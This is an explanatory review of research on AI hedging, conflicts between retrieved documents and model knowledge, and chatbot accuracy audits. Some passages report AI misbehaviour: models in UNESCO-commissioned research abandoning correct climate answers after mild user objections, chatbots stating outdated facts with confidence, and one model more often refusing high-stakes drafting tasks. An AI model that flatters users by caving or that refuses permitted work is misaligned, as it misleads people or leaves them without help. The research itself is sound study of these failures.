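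This differs from Kim and colleagues' result because their participants could look things up. A reader can use a hedge to decide which answer to doubt, but she needs knowledge or a source to find a better one. Poelitz and colleagues describe a similar finding by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), who showed people numerical confidence scores. People accepted recommendations more often when the scores were high, but their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A similar cause may explain the earlier finding by Villavicencio and colleagues that showing a model's uncertainty didn't reliably improve accuracy.

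### Hedges on wrong moves

Poelitz and colleagues came closest to testing whether well-placed hedges help people catch errors. They showed 210 people in the United Kingdom recorded sessions in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle pieces to place. The person could see the target pattern but not the model's board. Participants took that person's role and chose whether to accept each move, undo it, ask the model to explain, or give a clearer instruction.

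Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves. In two of them, the researchers added a hedge to some of the AI's messages, after a precise description of the piece the AI had placed.

| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | How confident the AI seemed (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% | 86 |
| Message with a description | 57% | 79% | 86 |
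| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% | 59 |
| Description, hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% | 57 |
| Original message with the board visible | 30% | 65% | 83 |

Hedges account for only about half of the fall in acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 36%. Describing the piece cut acceptance by 21 points, a clearly significant effect. Someone who asked for a pink spiral and reads that the AI placed a blue one can see the mistake without any hedge. Adding hedges cut acceptance by another 21 points, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). On the moves that carried a hedge, acceptance fell from 59% to 34%, with stronger statistical evidence (p = 0.014). The small drop in acceptance of right moves was not significant.

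Poelitz and colleagues used an answer key to place these hedges, but hedged only about half of the wrong moves. Acceptance of the unhedged wrong moves also fell, from 51% to 37%. The researchers did not test this drop, but it resembles the wider caution in Kim's first-person group.

With these hedges, participants judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. No difference between the two groups' decisions was significant, though a study of this size could miss a moderate one. A good hedge could therefore replace looking at the work directly, at least when a description comes with it.

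Poelitz and colleagues also tried a hedging rule that a developer could use, since a product has no answer key to show which moves are wrong. They hedged a move whenever the model's stated beliefs about which piece the person meant were spread widely enough. Of the moves this rule hedged, 69% were wrong, only slightly more than the roughly 64% of all moves that were wrong.

When the rule hedged a right move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. This is the most alarming figure in the study, but the evidence for it is among the weakest because Poelitz and colleagues did not test it for significance. They did test the drop across all right moves, hedged or not, and it was not significant (p = 0.09). The drop on wrong moves that the rule had hedged, from 57% to 41%, was not significant either (p = 0.22). On wrong moves that the rule had failed to hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%,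 perhaps because participants took the missing hedge as reassurance, but this rise was also untested.

The gap between participants' acceptance of right and wrong moves was 27 points smaller when hedges came from the model's own uncertainty than when they came from the answer key, a significant difference. The experiment therefore shows that hedges work much better in the right places. It doesn't establish that misplaced hedges are worse than none, although Poelitz and colleagues say such hedges "can do more harm than good".

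Whether these hedges help also depends on the stakes. If 64 of 100 moves are wrong, as in the study, the model's own hedges would lead participants to accept about 4 fewer wrong moves and about 7 fewer right ones than a description alone would. These poor hedges would still be worth having if accepting a wrong move did more than about one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

The participants had nothing at stake. Their choices did not alter the recorded game, and asking the AI to explain took them no time. The moves also came from early, difficult rounds. People who work with a system that is usually right might react differently to an occasional hedge.

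### Tone and language

Some studies vary the tone of all the advice rather than which pieces are hedged. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from a GPT model. Advice that expressed a medium level of uncertainty did best, regardless of its accuracy. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a paper on people's preferences for AI assistants, describes what appears to be the same experiment but reports that people were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that added hedges or expressions of certainty. The experiment therefore may not show that models should always hedge a little.

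The two descriptions are consistent if "medium" meant the plain wording. The result would then be evidence against routine hedging as much as against boasting. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy, as Kim's first-person group shows. Players preferred the same tone whether the advice was more or less accurate, so a developer who tuned a model to please them would have had no reason to match its wording to its accuracy.

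People also differ in how much they want to hear about uncertainty. *Why Bother Me Again?* cites a scale for measuring this, which Ratcliff and Wicke developed in a 2023 experiment with science news. Disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect in that experiment, but this could be because some readers welcomed it and others were put off.

The same hedge can have less effect in another language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 French-English, 45 German-English and 45 Japanese-English bilinguals. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of a model's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Each person did this in both languages, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether one nationality is more trusting than another.

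Bilingual Japanese speakers relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in everyday Japanese, so a listener has less reason to take one as a sign of doubt. French and German hedges had much the same effect as English ones. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely even more on replies that open plainly than on replies that open by expressing certainty.

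Language models reproduce these habits of speech. When Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to include its certainty in its answers, 59% of its Japanese expressions were weak, such as "I think". In English, 96% of its answers used moderate or strong wording. Japanese users discount the extra hedges, so a developer could not tell from a count of hedges whether those users were better protected.

They also rely more on confident wording. Participants relied on strongly worded replies 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by the error rates of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, which were 15% in Japanese and 11% in English. This gave the chance that someone relies on a confident error as 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English. The estimate is rough because the reliance rates came from geography questions and the error rates from exam questions.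 It also assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers, which is reasonable when they see only the opening words.

### How much people check

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people nearly always chose to look up a doubtful answer. Kim's participants saw whole answers and had to look things up themselves, which they did much less often. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones, a significant difference. In the group without AI answers, people searched for 93% of the questions.

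Even those reports may overstate how much participants checked. Participants said they had read the linked sources for about two thirds of the questions, but the logs recorded a click for only about a third. Some apparently read only the titles of the links. Habit also affected who clicked. In the impersonal group, 50 of the 94 people never opened a link and 17 opened at least one for every question, so only the other 27 could have been deciding whether to click based on the hedges.

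People who saw impersonal or first-person hedges took no longer overall than people who saw no hedges, who averaged 2.13 minutes per question. But people who saw impersonal hedges spent about 23 seconds longer on questions with hedged answers than on questions with plain ones (2.23 minutes compared with 1.84). For first-person hedges, the difference was about 11 seconds and was not significant. The hedges may have shifted people's attention from plain answers to hedged ones.

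Because the hedges appeared at random, people spent the extra seconds on right answers as often as on wrong ones. Kim and colleagues also caution that they could not measure time or source use as reliably online as in a laboratory. Two minutes spent on a yes-or-no question is also weak evidence of how much work it takes to check a long report.

The AI answers seem to have slowed people down more than the hedges did. People who saw no AI answers took only 1.57 minutes per question and were right 74.2% of the time, so they were faster and more accurate than people who saw plain AI answers. A system that is wrong half the time leaves its users worse off than a search engine does, and in this experiment hedging recovered most of the lost accuracy but none of the lost time.

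### When hedges become routine

*Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a browser extension that alerts people to risks while they use ChatGPT or Claude, cites evidence that people pay less attention to repeated security warnings over time and comply with them less. It recommends limiting redundant warnings and interrupting users only for serious concerns. It also says that longer trials are needed to show whether people still notice useful alerts once the tool is no longer new.

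The same may happen to hedges, but the experiments described here are too short to tell. Kim's participants each saw four hedges in a session of about 20 minutes, and Poelitz's sessions took about 24 minutes. Someone who uses a chatbot at work could see more hedges in a morning than any of these participants did.

People might learn to skip hedges even faster than security warnings, because a warning interrupts the user and a hedge is only a few words in a sentence. But someone who checks hedged answers finds out how often they were wrong, and has a reason to keep checking if most of them were. Poelitz and colleagues cite Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), who found that the accuracy people observe affects their acceptance of a model's advice more than its stated confidence does. Hedges would then lose their effect if the hedged answers kept turning out to be correct, which becomes more likely as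 models improve.

Hedging could also make a model seem more expert, if it hedges some answers more than others rather than hedging everything. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI refusals, cites research in which advisors sometimes seemed more expert when they were more confident about some predictions than others.

### Highlighting or withholding the doubtful part

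A developer can mark doubt without words by highlighting the uncertain part of an answer, whereas a hedge at the top could apply to anything below it. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with such highlights, one in code completion and one in search. They take the results as encouraging, particularly when the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. But highlights depend on the same information as hedges, so if the model's confidence separates right from wrong as poorly as it did in the puzzle task, they will mark the wrong passages too. Readers also can't learn from a highlight why the model is unsure.

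The other option is to withhold the doubtful answer. Kim's participants who saw no AI answers give a rough idea of the effect, since they had to find everything themselves. On questions the system got wrong, they were right 13 percentage points more often than people who saw the wrong answer with a first-person hedge. On questions it got right, they were right 11 points less often than people who saw a hedged right answer. These differences imply that people are more accurate with a hedged answer than with none if its chance of being wrong is below about 47%.

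Together with the 26% threshold for first-person hedges, this gives a simple policy for readers like those in Kim's study. The model would answer plainly when its chance of error is below about 26%, hedge between 26% and 47%, and withhold the answer above that. Hedging improves accuracy by at most two percentage points over the better of the other two options, which is less than the uncertainty in the estimates. With impersonal hedges the middle range disappears, and the model would answer plainly up to about 35% and withhold above that. These thresholds are based only on accuracy and come from eight questions, so they shouldn't be used to decide what a product should do. They do suggest that a hedge is most useful on answers that are doubtful but still more likely right than wrong.

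Withholding an answer also affects trust. According to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, people may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence, and an explanation makes refusals more acceptable. Kim's fourth group didn't know an AI answer existed, so its results don't show how people would react to a system that repeatedly declined to answer.

When a model is unsure because a request is unclear, it can ask what the user meant. Poelitz and colleagues tested how often three models would do this by replaying the recorded puzzle instructions to them. With images of the board, GPT-5 asked a question on 22% of the turns where the original move had been wrong and 11% of those where it had been right. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show a pattern. When the models asked, they almost always named the pieces they could not tell apart, so the person could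 have resolved the ambiguity by describing one piece more precisely.

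## Presenting competing sources instead of one answer

There are four reasons for a model to give more than one answer: the model may lack the information to answer, its sources may conflict, the request may be ambiguous because the user left out a detail the answer depends on, or experts may disagree.

If the training text never gave a person's birthday, the model can't reliably state it. It should search, decline to answer, or offer a hedged guess.

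*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Stanford HAI's audit of six commercial chatbots, asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article behind the question reported 7%, but one chatbot answered 10% after finding an industry website that gave 10–12%. A better reply would give both figures, name their sources and, if possible, explain the difference.

Which?, a British consumer organisation, reports that when asked "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT replied that insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen countries. The law requires it only of people travelling on a visa, and UK residents don't need a visa. ChatGPT could have asked whether the user needed one, or covered both cases in a sentence.

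Economists can read the same studies and still disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, partly because they differ over which workers and places to compare. A language model asked about this should set out the main positions, how much support each has, and what the dispute is about.

"I'm not sure" fits only the birthday case. In the other cases, the model can state with confidence that two figures are in circulation, that the rule depends on a visa, or that economists disagree. A hedge there wrongly suggests that someone else has an answer that the model lacks. Most of the people Kim and colleagues asked read hedges this way.

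The hedge would then lead the user to check the wrong thing. The traveller would look for a better website, although she already knows whether she needs a visa. The person asking about mariners would look for a single correct figure and might settle on the first she found, as the chatbot did. Someone asking about the minimum wage could keep checking without finding an agreed answer.

Some apparent conflicts shouldn't reach the user. If an old atlas and the government's website disagree about Palau's capital, a model that can see the dates should answer Ngerulmud.

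### When a document contradicts the model

In retrieval-augmented generation, a chatbot searches the web, adds the text of the documents it finds to the user's question, and writes an answer from the combination. Both the documents and what the model learned in training affect which words it writes, but nothing in the answer marks which of the two a word came from. If they conflict, the answer usually gives only one version. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, recall that in May 2024 a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. The advice came from a joke in a forum thread, and nothing in the answer showed that the model had any knowledge to the contrary.

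Models are more likely to keep to their own knowledge instead of a document when the document is implausible, according to *Task Matters* (2025), and they partly rely on that knowledge even when the task is to report what the document states. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that models were less likely to follow a document on facts that probably appeared often in their training data, judged by views of the relevant Wikipedia page.

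*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents changed models' answers more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change often. Users would want the reverse, since a document that contradicts a fixed fact is probably wrong, while one that names a different prime minister than the model does may be newer.

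In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether models tell the user about a conflict. They took exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept 86 that each of five recent models could answer correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, they generated a document supporting a wrong answer. They then asked the models to choose an answer and justify it in a few sentences. They did the same with two older sets of conflicting documents.

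Every question contained a conflict, but only about a third of the justifications mentioned it. On all but one set of questions, the models chose the document's wrong answer more than half the time. The psychology documents misled the models most, and the models gave the fewest warnings about them. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often.

Every model was much more likely to keep the right answer when it flagged the conflict. Flagging itself may not have prevented errors, though, because a model may flag a conflict mostly when it knows the fact well. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Chat products often hide the reasoning, so users would often not see these warnings.

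Luo and colleagues also used the false documents in realistic tasks, from updating a personal blog to drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused the high-stakes tasks, while GPT-5.4 usually did the work and was the most likely to correct the false claim. None of the five models was consistently more cautious when mistakes would matter more.

### Why the size of a disagreement doesn't settle it

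Some developers have tried to settle conflicts in favour of the documents. One method, context-aware decoding (CAD), computes the probability of each next word with and without the document, and favours words that the document makes more likely. In the usual setting, a word's new weight is the square of its probability with the document, divided by its probability without it.

Suppose a model alone would give Ngerulmud a 90% chance and Koror 10%, and an old atlas moves both to 50%. Context-aware decoding (CAD) weights each answer by the square of its new probability divided by its old one, which gives 2.5 for Koror (0.25/0.1) and 0.28 for Ngerulmud (0.25/0.9). The chance of answering Koror, which is wrong, therefore rises from 50% to 90%. *FIDES* (2026) reports that CAD made a Llama model follow altered documents more often (78% compared with 69% on one question set) but lowered its share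 of exactly matching answers from 34% to 30%.

A refinement called AdaCAD gives the document more weight the more the document changes the model's predictions. Pham and Tran prove that the size of this change can't help decide a conflict if it is the same whichever side is right. In their test, when the document was wrong, AdaCAD's weight averaged 0.375 on questions the model could answer correctly by itself and 0.367 on questions it got wrong, a difference well within chance.

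Bayes' rule can decide a conflict between a document and the model's own answer. The odds that the document is right rather than the model are the odds before looking at this case, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence would be if the document were right than if the model were right. Suppose the document is right in three conflicts for every one in which the model is right. In this case, the model has also given the same answer on every attempt, which happens six times as often when it is right. The odds are then 3 × 1/6, or one to two, so the model's answer is more likely to be right. Someone has to supply both numbers to apply Bayes' rule, whereas a fixed rule such as "follow the document" uses neither.

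### Two voices in one answer

Pham and Tran built a system in October 2026 that keeps both versions in the answer. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the question and the retrieved facts, and lists what it knows as short notes that confirm, contradict or add to those facts. It does this six times.
2. A small trained program estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many of the six attempts produced it. It then labels the note "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
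3. The model receives the original facts and the labelled notes. It reports what the facts give, what its own knowledge gives and whether the two conflict, then writes an answer in the form "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y."
4. If the user needs a single answer, another trained program chooses one or declines. It uses a stated figure for how often the retrieved facts are right.

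For Palau, the answer might read "According to the provided information, the capital is Koror. I am confident that it is Ngerulmud."

Collecting the notes separately greatly improves accuracy. On questions that the Qwen model could answer by itself, it got only 8% right when the retrieved facts were wrong and it was allowed to use its own knowledge. It got 67% right when it was given its notes.

The labels depend on a note's relevance as well as its chance of being true. The program raises the confidence of notes that bear directly on the answer and lowers it for side details. By calculation, a directly useful note earns "I am confident" once it is 67% likely to be true, but a side detail has to be 94% likely. Readers have no way of knowing that the thresholds differ.

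### Whether two voices reduce errors

The main test used 675 questions with facts from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. Each question came in four versions, in which the retrieved facts were correct, lacked the fact needed for the answer, had a wrong fact in its place, or included both the right and wrong facts. The scores below are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. All are for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. The plain reader is the same model answering in one step. Universal self-consistency (USC) picks the most consistent of several answers, and Astute RAG relies mainly on the model's own knowledge.

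| Method | Correct facts | Fact missing | Wrong fact | Right and wrong facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
| USC | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 | 29.4 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| Two voices | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 | 45.3 |

The overall figures favour methods that treat documents as unreliable, since only one version in four was fully correct. In a mixture of only correct and wrong facts, the plain reader would beat Astute RAG once more than about 65% of the facts were correct, and would beat the two-voice system once more than about 93% were. The 93% figure assumes that the two-voice system keeps its original setting of 25% for the share of retrieved facts that are correct. Pham and Tran found that when they changed this setting to the true share, the system was never significantly worse than the best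 alternative.

Methods that amplify the retrieved document did worst on questions where the document was wrong but the model could answer correctly without it. On 267 such questions for a small Llama model, the plain reader was right 12% of the time and wrong 20%, and it mostly declined to answer. CAD was wrong 48% of the time and AdaCAD 70%. The two-voice system was wrong about as often as the plain reader (16.5%) but was right 32% of the time.

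Pham and Tran also counted wrong answers given without notice of a conflict. When the retrieved fact was wrong, these fell from 69% to 11% of Qwen's answers and from 26% to 14% of Llama's. Qwen improved mostly by giving fewer wrong answers. By calculation, its wrong answers dropped from 69% to about 22%, and half of those remaining carried a notice. Llama's dropped only from 26% to about 23%, so it improved mostly by attaching notices to errors it still made. The comparison also disadvantages the plain reader, which was instructed to give a name and no explanation.

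When a system reports a conflict between the retrieved facts and the model's own answer, the user has to decide which to believe. With Qwen, the system reported a conflict on 77% of the questions with a wrong fact and 13% of those with correct ones. At these rates, if 90 of 100 sets of retrieved facts were correct, about 19 answers would report a conflict. The retrieved facts would be right in about 11 of them, the model in about 5, and neither in about 3. If only half of the sets were correct, the model would be right in these conflicts nearly four times as often as the retrieved facts. To choose well, the user needs to know how reliable the documents usually are, and she will rarely have a figure for it. A program would need the same figure to make the choice for her.

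The wording of the model's own claims could help her choose. Their accuracy fell as the stated confidence weakened:

| Wording of the model's own claim | Qwen: claims, share right | Llama: claims, share right |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or similar | 626, 80% | 1,025, 71% |
| "I believe" or similar | 120, 42% | 484, 51% |
| "Not sure" or similar | 99, 28% | 237, 30% |
| None of these | 1,758, 59% | 712, 61% |

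But two thirds of Qwen's claims and 29% of Llama's contained none of this wording. By calculation, Qwen's unmarked claims contained about 73% of its errors. The notes came with labels that Qwen was instructed to match, but it usually left that information out of the final sentence. Qwen's unmarked claims, which readers would probably take as confident, were right much less often than those it marked as confident.

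Pham and Tran developed the system on questions of this kind, and they expect weaker results elsewhere. On ClashEval, a set of mostly altered documents, the Llama version beat the methods that amplify the document but lost to one that ignores documents. On questions about housing law, which the Qwen model got wrong 60% of the time by itself, the system scored 2 and the plain reader 11. Adding the model's own answer is useful only if the model has some knowledge of the subject. Pham and Tran ran no user study, so nobody knows whether people would notice the conflicts or choose well between the two versions.

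*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that question-answering models are poorly calibrated when the retrieved passages conflict, which is a reason to be cautious about their confidence in such cases. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) lists five families of methods, one of which shows the user an answer from each source, but most of the others aim for a single better answer.

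### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published the first results of its chatbot assessment in October 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

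The five criteria were factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources, admits its limits and separates fact from opinion. A chatbot could therefore do well on transparency by citing good sources even if it hedges badly.

Full Fact calls the results mixed. Many answers were reliable, and none of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods around the more sensitive questions. But where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules, several chatbots gave one answer as if it applied across the UK. This is the missing-detail problem again. Users needed to be told, for example, that the rule is different in Scotland, and "I'm not sure" would not have told them that.

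Other errors came from outdated information. TRT Haber reports that on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, which the government had raised to £9.95 in June 2025. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

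Repeating the questions also exposed uncertainty. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Someone who asked once would have seen only one year, given without any hedging. The variation may come partly from the chatbots' search results, which can also change from day to day.

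Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day. That is too few questions to estimate how often chatbots err in general. Daily repetition is better suited to showing whether a chatbot's answers change without warning. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity promises to publish the full results, and it plans further reports over the next year.

### The case against listing sources

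A list of sources can create false balance by presenting strong and weak evidence as if they deserved equal weight. Chatbots are prone to this because they don't choose their sources well. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a test in which Forum AI, a startup, put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. In 35% of answers about foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as RT or the Global Times. A list that set RT beside an independent news agency, without comment, would leave the user to judge which was more reliable.

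When Pham and Tran added a wrong fact next to the right one, the plain Qwen reader's score fell from 70.5 to 46.5, although the right fact was still there. People shown competing sources also have to pick out the right fact, though they may do it better than Qwen did.

Users may also lack the knowledge to judge the sources, as the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments did on specialised questions. The person who asked about mariners would have to choose between a news article and an industry website, and couldn't tell from their names which had the better figure. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, writes that he founded the service Metafact because web search left people to weigh the evidence from a list of links. A chatbot that lists competing sources partly does the same.

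Citations may also raise trust in an answer even when readers don't open them, and many of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked a link. In an earlier trial, Full Fact found a Gemini model claiming that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linking to fake news articles as evidence. A reader who saw the links without opening them would have had more reason to believe the claim than if there had been none.

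Forum AI states that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the startup graded the answers with its own AI model and did not measure readers' trust. Answers with many citations probably also make more claims, so they have more chances to contain an error.

Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is about 10% in an answer with five claims and 26% in one with fifteen. The Open Data Institute put more than 22,000 prompts about British public services to several models. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the models often gave long answers that buried the key facts or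 went beyond the official guidance, and rarely admitted not knowing. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, extra length also made readers more confident.

These objections apply mainly when sources conflict or experts disagree. When the answer depends on a detail the user left out, such as whether she needs a visa or which part of the UK she lives in, the model can answer for each case. The user then only has to know which case applies to her, without judging any source, and two short answers usually take less space than a list of links.

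### Weighing the sources and saying why

Defenders of presenting competing sources can reply that a model can indicate which source is better and why, instead of giving an unsorted list, so that a user who disagrees can see what to check. This reply has to meet different demands when the question is settled than when it is contested.

If a user asks whether carbon dioxide is the main cause of present climate change, a model that weighs the evidence should answer yes and state how confident climate scientists are. It should mention a dissenting source only to explain why that source deserves little weight. Presenting the dissenter as the other side would be false balance, and answering "I'm not sure" would be worse.

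Models can often give a correct answer but don't always keep it when a user objects. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes research by University College London for UNESCO, in which 33 models answered straightforward climate questions correctly about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment with 15 of them, users disputed correct answers over several rounds, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Eight out of ten switches to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection. A user merely claiming to be a climate sceptic made no difference, according to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), a Russian report on the same research. The objections contained little or no new evidence, so a model that was weighing sources would have ignored them.

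The models were also worse at judging the strength of evidence than at recalling facts. When asked how confident climate scientists are in findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the leading models were right about 78% of the time and the smallest open ones 47%. IBTimes UK reports that the best models were 71% to 77% accurate at telling whether new evidence supported or contradicted a claim. A chatbot would need both skills to explain why one source is stronger than another, and it would get roughly a quarter of such judgments wrong, probably while sounding just as confident.

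The minimum wage is a harder case. A model that gave only one side's answer on whether raising it reduces employment would mislead the user about how much economists agree, but she would learn little from a list of ten studies. A useful reply might be "Economists disagree. Estimates range from almost no job losses to substantial ones, depending on the size of the rise and on which workers and places a study compares." She would then know why the estimates differ and could ask about the rise that concerns her.

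It is less clear whether models can do this reliably, because contested questions have no answer key for training or testing. Results on related tasks are discouraging. The models in the UNESCO research were right only 34% of the time when they had to assess the combined effect of two climate policies. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports on another study, in which ChatGPT judged whether more than 700 scientific claims were true or false. It was right about 80% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, but for some claims it answered "true" five times and "false" five times when given the same prompt ten times. Two people who asked it about the same dispute could therefore get opposite verdicts, each supported by reasons.

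McNeil adds that most health questions people ask chatbots, such as whether magnesium helps with sleep, have little evidence behind them and are not publicly debated. He reports that chatbots almost never answer these with "we don't know", which, unlike "I don't know", means that searching further won't produce a firm answer either. A single sentence about how little evidence exists would help the user more than a list of studies, which would make the question look like a well-researched dispute when there may be only a few small trials.
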